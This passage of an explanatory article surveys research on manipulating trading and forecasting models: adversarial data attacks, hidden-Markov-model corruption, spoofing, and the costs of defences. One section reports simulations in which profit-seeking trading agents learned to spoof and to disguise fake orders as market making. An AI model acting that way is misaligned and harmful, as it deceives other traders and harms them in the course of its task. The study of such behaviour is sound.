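Neither example is financial, and both attackers know the victim's model, its aims and even the true data that will arrive during the attack. Spoofers know much less. They could copy the gradual approach by building up fake orders slowly, but the longer those orders stay in the book, the more likely someone is to fill them.

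*Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models* (2020) attacks forecasts without a monitor. Its target is a model that Amazon offers in its SageMaker toolkit. The model forecasts by simulating many possible futures, so the attacker has to work out how changes in past data affect the random draws. The paper compares two ways of doing this and finds that only one produces attacks with small changes to the data. It also extends the attack to a Bayesian setting.

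### Making a calm market look turbulent

Some traders use a hidden Markov model, in which the market is always in one of several states that nobody can observe directly. Suppose there are two states, calm and turbulent, and the market has a 95% chance of staying in the same state from one day to the next. Large price moves occur on 10% of calm days and 50% of turbulent ones. A trader starts out 90% sure that the market is calm. One false report of a large move raises the probability of turbulence from 10% to 45%, which leaves the trader almost undecided. A second false report the next day raises it to 81%, which makes the trader wrongly confident that the market is turbulent.

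The second report also raises the model's estimate of the chance that the market was already turbulent on the first day, from 45% to 77%. Re-estimating an earlier state in this way is called smoothing, while estimating the current state is called filtering and finding the most likely sequence of states is called decoding. *Manipulating Hidden-Markov-Model Inferences by Corrupting Batch Data* (Caballero, Camacho and colleagues, 2024) sets out attacks on all three. It uses adversarial risk analysis, which Arce and colleagues used for defence, from the attacker's side. The attacker corrupts a batch of recorded data, so the closest financial equivalent would be a firm that sells price histories, or an employee who prepares them. Someone who sells protection against turbulence would have a motive, though the paper is about methods and doesn't document such a case.

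In *Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model*, Yiu, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues (2026) describe another weakness in models that add new states as data arrive. An extreme value can distort the model's estimate of the current state and also make it create a state that doesn't exist. Their method gives less weight to observations far from the forecast, and they prove that this limits the influence of contaminated data even if a whole batch is bad. The method is meant for accidental outliers, not deliberate attacks. A gradual attack like Naveiro's keeps each value close to the forecast, so this weighting would probably do little to stop it. The model may also react more slowly to a real crash, because the first day of a crash looks like an outlier.

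### Trading agents that discover spoofing

Software can learn to spoof without a person thinking of it first. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) reviews simulations in which this happened. In one, a trading agent told only to maximise profit discovered spoofing whenever it could place and cancel limit orders. In another, a model that generated orders learned to spoof and to disguise the fake orders as ordinary market making.

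*Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) first checked that spoofing was profitable in its simulated market. Only 10 of the 1,010 background traders used the order book to predict prices, and spoofing harmed those 10. Larger fake orders did more harm, up to a limit, while smaller ones drew less response and earned the spoofer less.

An agent may manipulate a market even if none of its individual orders looks suspicious. In *Spoofing and Manipulating*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024) describe manipulation that arises only when an algorithm takes certain actions in a particular sequence, without intending to mislead. They conclude that conditions on the Nasdaq exchange are conducive to algorithms learning to do this, but they don't identify an algorithm that has done it.

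A law that defines spoofing by intent is hard to apply in cases like these. A prosecutor could try to show that the people who trained or ran the agent knew what it was doing. That would be difficult if they had only told it to make money and never looked at its cancelled orders.

### What the defences cost honest traders

Exchanges and regulators search for suspicious order patterns, but honest traders also cancel most of their orders. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that traders cancel 95% of limit orders on Nasdaq, half of them in less than a second. Suppose 100 of a million order patterns are spoofing. A detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest produces 90 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Investigators then have to ask many innocent traders why they cancelled their orders.

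A fee for each cancelled order would make spoofing more expensive. In the earlier example with a single unit to sell, a fee of 0.024 would remove the profit however many fake offers the manipulator posted. But an honest market maker that cancels 19 of every 20 orders would pay about 0.46 in fees for each order filled, more than the 0.30 gap between its opening prices. It would have to either widen the gap or cancel less often and risk trading at outdated prices. Critics also warn that such fees could slow a market's recovery after a crash.

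Exchanges could instead hide part of the order book. Wang and colleagues tested this with 64 ordinary traders and one who could choose to spoof. The table shows the ordinary traders' total gains when the exchange hides only the best bid and ask. Where the table gives a range, it covers several equilibria, and each figure is uncertain by roughly 100 to 180 either way.

| Market | Full book, no spoofing | Full book, spoofing possible | Best prices hidden, spoofing possible |
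|---|---|---|---|
| Small movements, very poor information | 42,225 | 41,793 | 41,948 |
| Medium movements and information | 42,089 | 41,753–41,777 | 41,890–42,033 |
| Large movements, accurate information | 41,700–41,869 | 41,710 | 41,192–41,593 |

In the first market, hiding the best prices stopped the spoofing, but traders recovered only about a third of their losses from it because they also lost useful information. In the third market, hiding the prices left traders worse off than they would have been with an open order book and a spoofer. A spoofer could try to uncover the hidden prices with small test orders, but in the simulations the effort and risk usually outweighed the gain.

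Traders can also protect themselves by ignoring part of the order book. In the simulations, the best bid and ask were the most useful prices to learn from, and ignoring the level just behind them cost learners little. When traders could choose which level to ignore, spoofing no longer significantly reduced their gains. The right level to ignore may be different in real markets. Simulated spoofers did best by placing orders just behind the best price, but *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) cites evidence that real spoofers place theirs deep in the book, presumably because other traders are unlikely to fill them there.

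A cautious trader could therefore give less weight to every order behind the best price. But this would also discount genuine orders from large investors willing to buy if the price falls, so the trader would be slower to notice real demand. To mislead this trader, a spoofer would have to post fake orders at the best price, where other traders might fill them before the spoofer can cancel them.
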